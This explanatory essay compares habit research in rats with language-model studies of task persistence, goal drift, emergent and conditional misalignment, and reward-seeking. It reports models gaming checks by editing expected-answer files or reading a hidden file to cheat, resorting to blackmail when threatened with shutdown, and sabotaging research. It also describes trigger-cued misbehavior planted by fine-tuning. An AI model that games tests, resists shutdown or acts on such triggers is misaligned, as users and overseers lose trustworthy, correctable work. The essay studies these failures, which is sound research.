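Suppose the two numbers are 1.2 and 1.0 before training, so ρ₀ is 1.2. Later they are 0.22 and 0.20, so ρ is 1.1. The model now assigns the response a much higher probability under both tasks, but the relative difference between the tasks is smaller. The penalty is 0.3 × log(1.2/1.1), or about 0.026.

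The researchers tested the remedy on kinds of tasks absent from training. Averaged over the three environments, success rates were higher with the remedy than with ordinary fine-tuning: 47.6% versus 42.5% for Qwen3-8B, 52.6% versus 47.1% for Qwen3-14B, and 40.1% versus 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The remedy also lowered Qwen3-8B's persistence.

The remedy worked only when the substitute task resembled the original. In ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded 32.3% of the time with similar substitutes but 24.7% with random ones, about the same as with no remedy. This may be because the recorded response is already unlikely under an unrelated task, so the comparison teaches the model very little.

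A version for reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's success rate in ALFWorld from 46.7% to 59.4%. In WebShop, it reduced final persistence from 34.8% to 28.4%, still far above the 10% before training.

The remedy partly resembles training rats to take a different action for each of two foods, which keeps them sensitive to the value of each food. In both cases, the same surroundings can call for different responses. But TPNLL only makes the wrong response less likely, without showing the model what to do instead.

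### How close is this to devaluation?

Each part of the rat experiment has a rough counterpart in Liu and colleagues' second test.

| Devaluation in rats | Task replacement |
|---|---|
| The lever and its surroundings are the cue | The history, current observation and available actions are the cue |
| A food pellet is the outcome | The result that the task asks for is the outcome |
| Illness makes the pellet worthless | A new task makes the old action unsuitable |
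| Rats get more training sessions | Models get more training updates |
| Pressing delivers nothing during the test | The agent chooses one action and never sees its result |

The comparison fails in an important way. A rat learns to press a lever because pressing brings it food, whereas most of these models learned by copying another agent's actions. Copying is closer to the value-free account of habits, in which repetition strengthens an action whether or not it is rewarded. Increased persistence after imitation therefore provides little evidence about the effect of reward. Only the experiment with Qwen3-4B addresses the effect of reward.

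The other difference is that devaluation changes what the rat wants, while a new task changes what somebody else wants from the agent. An agent may persist with the old task because it gives the new instruction little weight, even though it might stop at once if it no longer valued the result. The agent also isn't told that the task has changed. The prompt states one task at the top and then shows steps toward a different one, so the agent might reasonably doubt the task description.

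So the persistence results resemble the effect of overtraining in rats, but they don't establish the same cause.

### A key with no door

Objects can influence a language agent even if it has never used them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to cross a grid in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

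The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it toward the key. However, about 97% of all its moves were optimal, and some of the others would have led toward the key by chance.

In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

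Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the task in the prompt did not fully suppress this association. A simpler explanation may be that the agent gave too much weight to an instruction that didn't apply. Even when the grid had no door, the prompt included a description of how keys open doors and emphatic instructions to pick up the key first.

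Langosco and colleagues' agents collected spare keys after training in which keys had been useful. Arghal and colleagues did not train their agent to collect keys, so they can't say how its attraction to keys developed. Telling the agent that keys no longer open anything, while leaving them in the grid, would be closer to a devaluation test.

### Old goals that linger

During a long job, an agent builds up a history that can interfere with a later change of goal. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it by having language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. In one experiment, the agent's main goal was to reduce emissions, but the researchers instructed it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. They then measured whether it bought the right stocks and sold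 the old ones.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. Even after 64 steps under the hardest conditions, it left only a small share of its old stocks unsold. Failing to sell old stocks was generally a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, so the original instructions probably don't lose much influence just because the text gets longer. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless strings. The agents later did worse when the context contained more of these strings, which suggests that they were continuing a pattern. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive, because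 most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.

The models' weights did not change during these experiments, so the models were not being trained in the usual sense. Still, repeating an action within one long context seems to make a model more likely to take that action again, even after the goal has changed.

Newer models did better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.1 and found that they consistently recognized when to switch goals, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fully adjust their portfolios. But many of the newer models drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through and inherited its history.

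In a test very close to task replacement, Menon and colleagues also rewrote the original instructions after 15 steps, changing the goal from maximizing profit to reducing emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but a version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched.

This is a little like Hardwick's experiment, in which well-practiced people gave the old response mainly when they had no time to think. But reasoning helped Sonnet in only some experiments. The models that continued may also have missed the edit, or treated the history as a better guide to what the user wanted.

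*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on web tasks in which simulated users announced changes partway through. When a user corrected a mistake in the original request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half of the corrected tasks within about 15 further actions. Most models completed almost none without the correction. The message clearly redirected the agent, and some of the failures may only mean that the task was too hard.

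### When reward makes switching more likely

Persistence rose during Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, but reward does not always make agents more persistent. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended on whether the model already switched often enough for reward to strengthen switching.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text games. In a typical game, the agent has to open a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. The key normally works, but fails by bad luck one time in five. Occasionally the lock has changed, and then only the hammer works. After *k* failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

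π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

where *v* is how often locks change. If *v* is 0.05, the probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. When the agent has only one attempt left, the hammer is the better bet once the probability exceeds about 44%. So it should try the key twice before it switches.

Before reinforcement learning, the models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, much like the player whose games they were trained on. Reinforcement learning lowered the probability to 10% after one failure, when it was too early to switch, and raised it to 77% after two, when switching helped.

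The result was different when the original games rarely showed the player switching in time. When the player chose the hammer in no more than 1 in 232 decisions made after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. The models kept earning reward with the key and hardly ever tried the hammer. Reinforcement learning reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half.

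More training could overcome this. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at the 1-in-232 level. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model can learn switching from a group only if at least one attempt switches and wins. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when the researchers expected about 35 such groups. Most runs learned to switch for all nine tested obstacles or for none, so successful runs seem to have learned a general rule.

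This may help explain the persistence in Liu and colleagues' experiment, although neither study tested the connection. In ordinary training, an agent's history matches its task. The agent has no chance to earn a reward for abandoning its earlier steps when the task changes, so reward can't strengthen that response.

The chest game tests whether an agent changes its method after seeing it fail. The chest is always worth opening, so an agent could play the game perfectly and still open chests when nobody needs them opened.

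### Models that act on new facts about reward

Some trained models respond when they learn something new about what earns reward. In 2025, Marks and colleagues studied an Anthropic model with a hidden objective. They used invented documents to teach it what reward models prefer. Højmark and colleagues, who later used a similar method, report that the model then behaved in line with those preferences.

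Besides the broken promises, Højmark and colleagues tested trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their documents again described the grader and another party as having opposite preferences, because a model given only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it. The documents also avoided describing how AI models behave, so that a model could not simply imitate the behavior described.

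This comparison used four saved copies of o3 instead of two. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, copies from later in training sided with the grader more strongly on average. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed comparatively little between copies.

For this kind of behavior, longer training with rewards made the model more sensitive to new information, the opposite of what overtraining does to rats.

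*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, distinguishes reward-seeking from a narrow cheating habit. A model might, for example, always add a marker that skips difficult tests without reasoning about reward. The study examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. After this training, the average difference between copies with opposite beliefs about the grader, measured on one choice of coding style, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Training a model to cheat can therefore make it much more responsive to what it believes the grader wants, but the size of the effect varies a lot.

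These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues'. The models that sided with the grader had learned new facts through further training, while the models that persisted had to reconcile a new task in the prompt with a history that favored a different one. The same model could adapt to what a grader prefers and still continue a half-finished job out of habit. Researchers could test this by teaching one of the late o3 copies that the grader now prefers double quotes, then giving it a half-written program that uses single quotes.

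## Language models that misbehave only when a cue from training is present

A language agent that persists with an old task repeats the kind of step it has practiced, but fine-tuning can also produce behavior that a model never practiced. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming examples in which the assistant always wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in many other ways.

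About 20% of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or extreme, but this rose to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can remove it from ordinary conversations but leave it in place when the prompt contains cues from the training data. They call the remaining misbehavior *conditional misalignment*.

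### Poison in the fish recipes

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of recipes. Every recipe for fish or seafood included something poisonous, such as a spoonful of crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. The other recipes were safe. The poisonous ones made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the mixture.

The test used eight open-ended questions that weren't about recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. Another model judged the answers. After training with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the model had to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner.

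GPT-4o did as well after fine-tuning as before on a truthfulness test that didn't mention fish, so the fine-tuning hadn't damaged it in general. GPT-4.1, however, gave misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions, even with only 10% poisonous recipes in its fine-tuning data.

The training data showed GPT-4o when to misbehave, much as a tone signaled to Bouton's rats when pressing would earn food. But while the rats performed the same behavior they had learned, GPT-4o's misbehavior spread beyond what it was trained on. It learned to put poison in fish dishes, and a mention of fishing then brought out bad answers on quite different subjects.

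A second experiment mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. The researchers again asked the models about things like boredom and money, with and without a prompt that told them to write their answers inside a small Python template.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o with coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

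Without the coding prompt, GPT-4o's rate of misbehavior stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1's below 2.1% in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. So in GPT-4o, a small share of harmless conversations almost eliminated misbehavior in ordinary conversation, but even a much larger share hardly reduced it when the cue was present.

Other code templates also raised the rate, and so did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though by less. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, showed the same pattern, including after training on bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

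### What harmless conversations removed

A developer who finds that a model has become misaligned will probably train it further on good behavior. Dubiński and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterward, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with none for a model that was never trained on the insecure code.

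That is roughly ten answers out of 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions. The later training did more than hide the problem, since it removed nearly all of the misbehavior, including most of what the coding prompt would otherwise have brought out. But a developer who tested the model without the coding prompt would have missed what was left, and one bad answer in 250 would produce many bad answers in a product with millions of users.

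Other remedies leave more of the bad behavior in place. *Inoculation prompting* adds a sentence to the training prompts that gives an innocent reason for the bad behavior, with the aim of making that behavior less likely when the sentence is absent. But the sentence can then become a cue that triggers the behavior.

In the clearest example, language models took on the identity of Adolf Hitler. Their training data included 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions also included a request for an unusual answer format. When the researchers asked the trained models their name and requested this format, 31% of the answers were "Hitler".

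The researchers then repeated the training with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the new models almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Those models, at least, seem to have responded more to the wording of the cue than to its meaning.

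Models trained with a different inoculation sentence responded only to that sentence and close paraphrases of it. Cues are therefore hard to predict, even for someone who has seen the training data, and much harder for a tester who hasn't.

### A model that learned to cheat for reward

These models learned by imitating examples, so the experiments can't show the effects of reward. The best evidence on those effects comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues summarize. A model learned through reinforcement learning to *reward hack*, or earn reward by cheating, and also became misaligned in other ways. MacDiarmid's team then gave it safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat.

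The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where the model used tools to carry out a task. A model that learns to misbehave through reward can therefore later behave well in one kind of situation but not in another.

In the Anthropic experiment, the misalignment had already spread to chat, and later safety training removed it only there. The safety training therefore apparently created the difference between chat and other settings. According to shard theory, reward itself should tie motives to situations. Either process could produce the same pattern of behavior, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which one did.

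Cue effects may also be weaker after reinforcement learning than after imitation, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, always with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When the training answers came from another model, the same instruction later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When they came from GPT-4.1 itself, the rate was 11.6%. In a similar experiment, the rate was only 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on examples that included written reasoning. But none of these runs used reward, and the researchers leave the full test with reinforcement learning to future work.

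### Good advice in the wrong place

A model can also learn to misbehave from examples that contain nothing wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, then asked them similar questions in a setting where the same advice would be harmful. For example, it is good practice for scientists to keep research data so that others can check the results, but an app shouldn't keep users' private data without permission.

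| What the training examples covered | What the test questions covered | Misaligned answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equality between men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data or code | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts by animals and soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

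The ranges cover the four models. The physical safety result is the weakest, because the two Llama models often gave bad answers on that subject before the training.

The effect, which Bakman and colleagues call *context confusion*, was mostly confined to the subject that resembled the training data. On the questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. Adding good examples from the affected subject to the privacy training reliably helped, but adding general safety examples didn't, even when they outnumbered the other examples four to one.

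The researchers had deliberately written test questions that used much the same words as the training examples. When they reworded the privacy questions, the models gave fewer bad answers, but still far more than before training. Avoiding the 20 words that most strongly encouraged the bad advice didn't eliminate it either. So shared words are only part of the cue.

The explanation seems to lie in how the models represent the questions. Before fine-tuning, a model's internal activity was already very similar for a training question and the matching test question. Fine-tuning shifted both in the same direction, and the researchers could activate the feature behind the bad advice by shifting a question's activity that way themselves.

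### What does the cue switch on?

A cue might trigger a *fixed response*, which is the simplest possibility and the closest to a habit. Context confusion could be an example. A model learns to recommend keeping data and does so again when a question looks similar, even though the original reason no longer applies.

The fish experiment doesn't fit this explanation. Its training examples taught the model to give recipes with poison in them, which wouldn't answer a question about making money. The model also couldn't have practiced a separate bad answer for each test question, because the training data contained no such questions. The cue must have affected something that many different answers have in common.

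The misbehavior might come from a *situational motive*, such as wanting to harm people, that becomes active only around fish or code. This would explain why poisoned food and bad advice appear together. But a wide range of misbehavior doesn't establish that the model has a goal. A person in a bad mood may be unpleasant about everything without trying to achieve anything. Most of the test answers were single replies to open questions, so the model couldn't observe a result or try again if its first attempt failed.

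The cue might instead bring out a *character* that the model learned from text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this view. To predict text, a language model has to represent many kinds of people and fictional characters. Developers then train it to write the lines of one character, the helpful Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program is probably malicious, so training on such programs makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

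This view also explains why inoculation works. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully. Likewise, when a user asks for insecure code, writing it is not evidence that the model is malicious.

Some changes after fine-tuning are unrelated to harm. Models trained to use old-fashioned names for birds have later given the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. This answer serves no obvious goal, but a character from that period would believe it.

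Wang and colleagues found a feature (a recognizable pattern of internal activity) in GPT-4o that becomes more active when fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment. Strengthening it makes the model behave worse, and suppressing it improves the model's behavior. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the fine-tuning seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned from such text.

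That supports the character explanation for emergent misalignment, but conditional misalignment needs further explanation, because the Assistant is pleasant in one conversation and malicious in the next. Marks and colleagues describe one possible mechanism, in which a model learns to switch between characters depending on the prompt. They imagine a model that has to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could play a well-informed person who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch, for those questions only, to someone who truthfully denies knowing about them because their knowledge ends in 2020.

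The fish model could likewise be playing one person with a strange grudge connected with fish, or it could be switching between two people, a good cook and a poisoner. Switching seems to me the more plausible explanation only if the model's training data includes many poisoners and hardly anyone with such a grudge, and nobody has tested this.

### Telling a motive from a character

The two explanations overlap because characters can have goals. In a set of fictional scenarios that Anthropic uses as tests, an AI with an assigned goal learns that the company is about to shut it down and that an employee is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from achieving the goal and that the affair gave them leverage. A goal-directed agent would connect an action to its outcome in this way, but so would an AI character in a thriller.

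In a useful experiment, staying in character would get in the way of doing harm. Suppose the coding prompt gives a model a motive to harm users. If a calm, friendly answer would do more damage than an openly hostile one, we would expect the model to give the friendly answer. We would also expect it to stop trying to do harm if it learns that nobody will read what it writes. A model that is only playing a villain might keep making threats in both cases, even though they would warn the user in the first and have no effect in the second.

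Even if the misbehavior depended on its outcome, the motive could have come from a character. Researchers could test this by leaving the cue in place and suppressing the feature for morally questionable characters. If the harmful choices disappeared together with changes in tone, beliefs and self-description, that would favor the character explanation. If the model became polite but kept seeking the same outcome, a separate motive would be more likely.

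Researchers could also change the text a model is trained on before its assistant training. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to this text made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better. The character explanation would gain support if these additions also changed the behavior that a coding prompt triggers after insecure-code training.

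The coding prompt resembles a drug cue that leads a former user to relapse, in that a behavior can be almost absent in ordinary settings and become more common when something from the time of learning reappears. But nobody has measured anything like craving in these models, such as whether a model will give something up for the chance to misbehave. The models in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments also learned without reward, so the cue had no reward to predict. And the coding prompt brings out kinds of answers that the model never gave in training, whereas a drug cue makes people seek the drug they used before.

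### How far does good behavior carry over?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that good behavior learned in training isn't always limited to the situations in which a model learned it. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three kinds of fictional test, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first tried training the model on examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. They also tried conversations in which the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma but didn't have to act for itself or use tools. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

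| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
| Cases like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with fuller ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| More cases of that kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations worked as well as the best test-like examples, with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the advice conversations also did best in a broader automated audit of its behavior. The audit result matters more than the test scores because a model can learn to pass a particular kind of test without changing much else.

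The training needed more than a different setting to work. The researchers had also used Claude to rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, hardly lower than with no additional training. Kutasov and colleagues think explaining why an action is right carries over better than demonstrating it.

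Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also helped. In one experiment, the two together lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model less harmful.

The study also contains evidence of narrow learning. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was chat without tools, and the researchers think this is largely why the models misbehaved as agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

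In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then relied less on the character from its safety training and more on how AIs behave in fiction. This partly fits the character explanation, with the name Claude acting as a cue for good behavior, but the model still misbehaved fairly often under that name.

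Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a broad judgment from experience with Anthropic's models, while Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on a few tests. The two are compatible. Some training carries over to very different situations, but developers can't count on it, and they can learn little about other cases from good results on cases that resemble the training.

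Other recent work has had encouraging results on problems that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for ten such problems, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on larger models. But Anthropic cautions that the researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which a model might learn to cheat.

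## How to run a devaluation test on a language model

In November 2026 Schulz and Scheuber published a proposal for a devaluation test on a language model, but nobody has run it yet. The test is meant for psychiatric research. People with OCD often keep responding for an outcome that has lost its value, perhaps because their goal-directed control is weak or their habits are too strong. Schulz and Scheuber want to know whether either problem is enough to produce the same persistence in a machine.

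The experiment would also show whether long training by reward turns a language model's actions into habits.

### The proposed experiment

Researchers reward two identical copies of a language model for their responses to cues, training one briefly and the other for much longer. They then devalue the outcome, either silently, by no longer rewarding it during an extra phase of training, or by announcing the change. Finally, they present the cues to both copies again without feedback.

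To help explain any persistence after devaluation, the researchers test whether the agent has learned which outcome each response earns. They also silence the pathway in the network that links the cue to the response, roughly as Manusky's group silenced neurons in mice.

| Test of an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome | Prediction if goal-directed control is weak | Prediction if habits are too strong |
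|---|---|---|
| Compare brief with long training | Similar persistence after both | Persistence only after long training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Poor knowledge | Intact knowledge |
| Silence the cue-to-response pathway | Persistence continues | Persistence stops |

Manusky's mice behaved as the right-hand column predicts.

Silencing is the most informative step, but it works only if researchers can distinguish the network's habit pathway from its goal-directed one. Schulz and Scheuber concede that this is rarely possible in current networks, because their representations are entangled. Without silencing, researchers must rely on behavior, which can be explained in more ways.

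Comparing only two lengths of training is also risky, since both could fall on the same side of the point where a habit forms. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) used 20 lengths, from 100 to 2,000 trials, in simulations of a much simpler agent. The agent chose between pressing a lever, which gave a reward of 1 with 50% probability, and leisure, which always gave 0.1. Pressing then gave no reward for 750 trials. The agent kept learning during those trials, so the simulation measured how much a habit had weakened by the end of them. A test on a language model could use a similar range of training lengths but freeze the weights beforehand.

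### Two ways to make an outcome worthless

A model with fixed weights can learn only from its context that an outcome has lost its value. Suppose a coding assistant has learned in training to edit test files, perhaps to get a passing result. A researcher could add a sentence to its prompt stating that the project is over and a script will delete the results unread. The researcher would give a control copy a sentence of the same length with the same information about a different project.

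This method doesn't change the weights, so it can't directly weaken the habit of editing. But the assistant may not believe the sentence, or may take it as a hint to stop editing. The sentence might also make the situation look like a test.

The alternative is to train the model further on the outcome alone, which is easier if the model can receive the outcome without performing the action. For example, one command might earn blue tokens and another red tokens, and the model might be rewarded only when it exchanges them. In the devaluation phase, the model would start with tokens in its account and have no access to the two commands. Exchanging blue tokens would earn nothing, so the model would learn to stop exchanging them.

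If the model could still use the command that earns blue tokens, training would make that command less likely whenever it led to a disappointing reward, so even a pure reflex would weaken. The rat experiments avoid this problem by keeping the rats away from the lever while the food is making them sick.

Further training has side effects even when it doesn't include the commands. Bakman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one subject shifted a model's answers on another subject that merely looked similar. A model that has learned to ignore blue tokens might avoid any command associated with blue. Researchers could check for this by including a command that mentions blue but earns no tokens, and by devaluing red tokens in another copy of the model.

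The opposite mistake is to see a habit where the model has only failed to combine two facts. A model may know that a command earns blue tokens and that blue tokens are worthless, yet not connect these facts because it learned them in separate phases. It would then keep using the command, even after very little training. Running the test both with and without written reasoning would help tell these cases apart. If longer training increased persistence only when the model had to answer immediately, the result would resemble the old responses that people gave under time pressure.

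Researchers can also fine-tune the model on invented documents that describe the outcome as worthless, much as Højmark and colleagues taught o3 what its grader rewarded. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that such documents produced much stronger belief when they stated the invented facts directly and stayed consistent with them. Realism mattered much less, and it made little difference which people or institutions made the claims. Researchers should therefore spend more effort on removing contradictions than on making the documents look official.

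### Varying the cue and the outcome together

To distinguish between a habit, a general goal and a context-dependent goal, researchers have to vary both the cue and the value of the outcome, which gives four conditions.

For the coding assistant, the cue is a programming session with test files and error messages. In the setting without the cue, the assistant might prepare an office budget, and an automatic check would compare its totals with the figures in a file. In either setting, it could pass the check by editing the file that holds the expected answer. In half the runs, the researchers tell it that nobody will use the result.

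The table gives invented rates at which the assistant changes the file.

| Explanation | Cue, passing matters | Cue, passing is worthless | No cue, passing matters | No cue, passing is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 90% | 85% | 20% | 15% |
| General goal | 90% | 10% | 88% | 9% |
| Context-dependent goal | 90% | 12% | 10% | 9% |

All three assistants behave identically in the first condition, which is the one that most resembles training. To tell them apart, we can calculate how much devaluation reduces the editing with and without the cue, then subtract:

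interaction = (drop with the cue) − (drop without the cue)

For the context-dependent goal, this is (90 − 12) − (10 − 9), or 77 percentage points.

| Explanation | Drop from devaluation with the cue | Drop from devaluation without the cue | Interaction | Drop from removing the cue while passing matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 5 | 5 | 0 | 70 |
| General goal | 80 | 79 | 1 | 2 |
| Context-dependent goal | 78 | 1 | 77 | 80 |

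The interaction between devaluation and the cue is close to zero for both a habit and a general goal, so it can't distinguish them by itself. Devaluation causes a large drop in behavior driven by a general goal, with or without the cue, while only removing the cue causes a large drop in habitual behavior.

With 200 independent runs in each condition, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 8 points for the context-dependent goal and 10 for the habit. That is precise enough to distinguish these three patterns, but not to tell whether the habit's 5-point drop is real. The researchers would also need to train several copies of the model, because repeated runs of one copy can't show how much the result depends on chance during training.

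Real results may not match any row. The well-practiced rats in Steinfeld and Bouton's experiments ignored devaluation in the familiar chamber but responded to it in a new one. In an assistant that behaved similarly, devaluation might lower the rate from 90% to 85% in familiar surroundings and from 60% to 10% in new ones. The interaction would be 5 − 50, or −45 points, which would indicate a habit in familiar surroundings and a goal elsewhere.

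The rate may also be low without the cue because the assistant didn't notice that it could edit the figures in the budget file. Researchers should tell the assistant in both settings that the file is editable, and check that it can change the file when a user asks.

### Blocking the usual route

An agent pursuing an outcome should be able to look for another way to get it. Suppose training rewarded the assistant for changing expected answers and never for any other trick. The researchers then make the file of expected answers read-only, but leave a settings file in which the assistant could mark the failing check as optional.

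If the assistant uses the settings file when passing matters and leaves it alone when passing is worthless, it has probably found a new way to pursue the goal of passing. An assistant with only a habit would try to edit the locked file or do the task honestly. The researchers should announce at the start that the locked file is read-only, because an error message halfway through would be feedback. Running the same test on the budget would show whether the goal is also active without the coding cues.

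This test can reveal something that devaluation misses. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes learners that store which situations usually follow from each starting point, separately from what those situations are worth:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

*M*(*s*, *s′*) is how often the learner expects to visit situation *s′* after *s*, with later visits counting for less, and *R*(*s′*) is the reward there. When a pellet becomes repulsive, *R* changes, and so does the value of pressing the lever. But if someone disconnects the lever, *M* still predicts a pellet until the learner has new experience with it. Such a learner would pass a devaluation test but could still fail to find a new route.

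Failing to find a new route doesn't prove that an agent lacks the goal, because the agent may not be capable enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring performance relative to capability:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

*R* is the agent's average score, *R₀* is the score from acting at random, and *R_c* is the score the agent could reach by fully using its abilities. In one task, a model measures toy blocks with an imprecise ruler and stacks the two tallest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that towers of two random blocks average 15 cm and that the model measures well enough that it could average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

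Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from simpler subtasks. Most models were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful. In the blocked-route test, researchers could compare how often the assistant finds the settings file unprompted with how often it does so when a user openly asks for a pass by any means.

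A high score on this measure doesn't rule out habit. Everitt and colleagues also considered counting how many measurements a model takes, but noted that models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, which would make them look very persistent.

*Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, describes a model that cheated much less often when it didn't need to. The model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to find a secret number by asking a program whether its guesses were too high or too low. The program's code revealed which file contained the number. The model read that file in 76.8% of runs when 30% of the program's answers were wrong, but in only 8.1% when every answer was correct and an honest search was sure to succeed.

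If the model had a fixed response to seeing the file's location, that response should have persisted in both versions. Its behavior changed, which is evidence against a simple habit, although finding the number was worthwhile in both versions. *Model Incrimination*, a later paper in the same line of work, concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking has a real preference for actions that take less effort.

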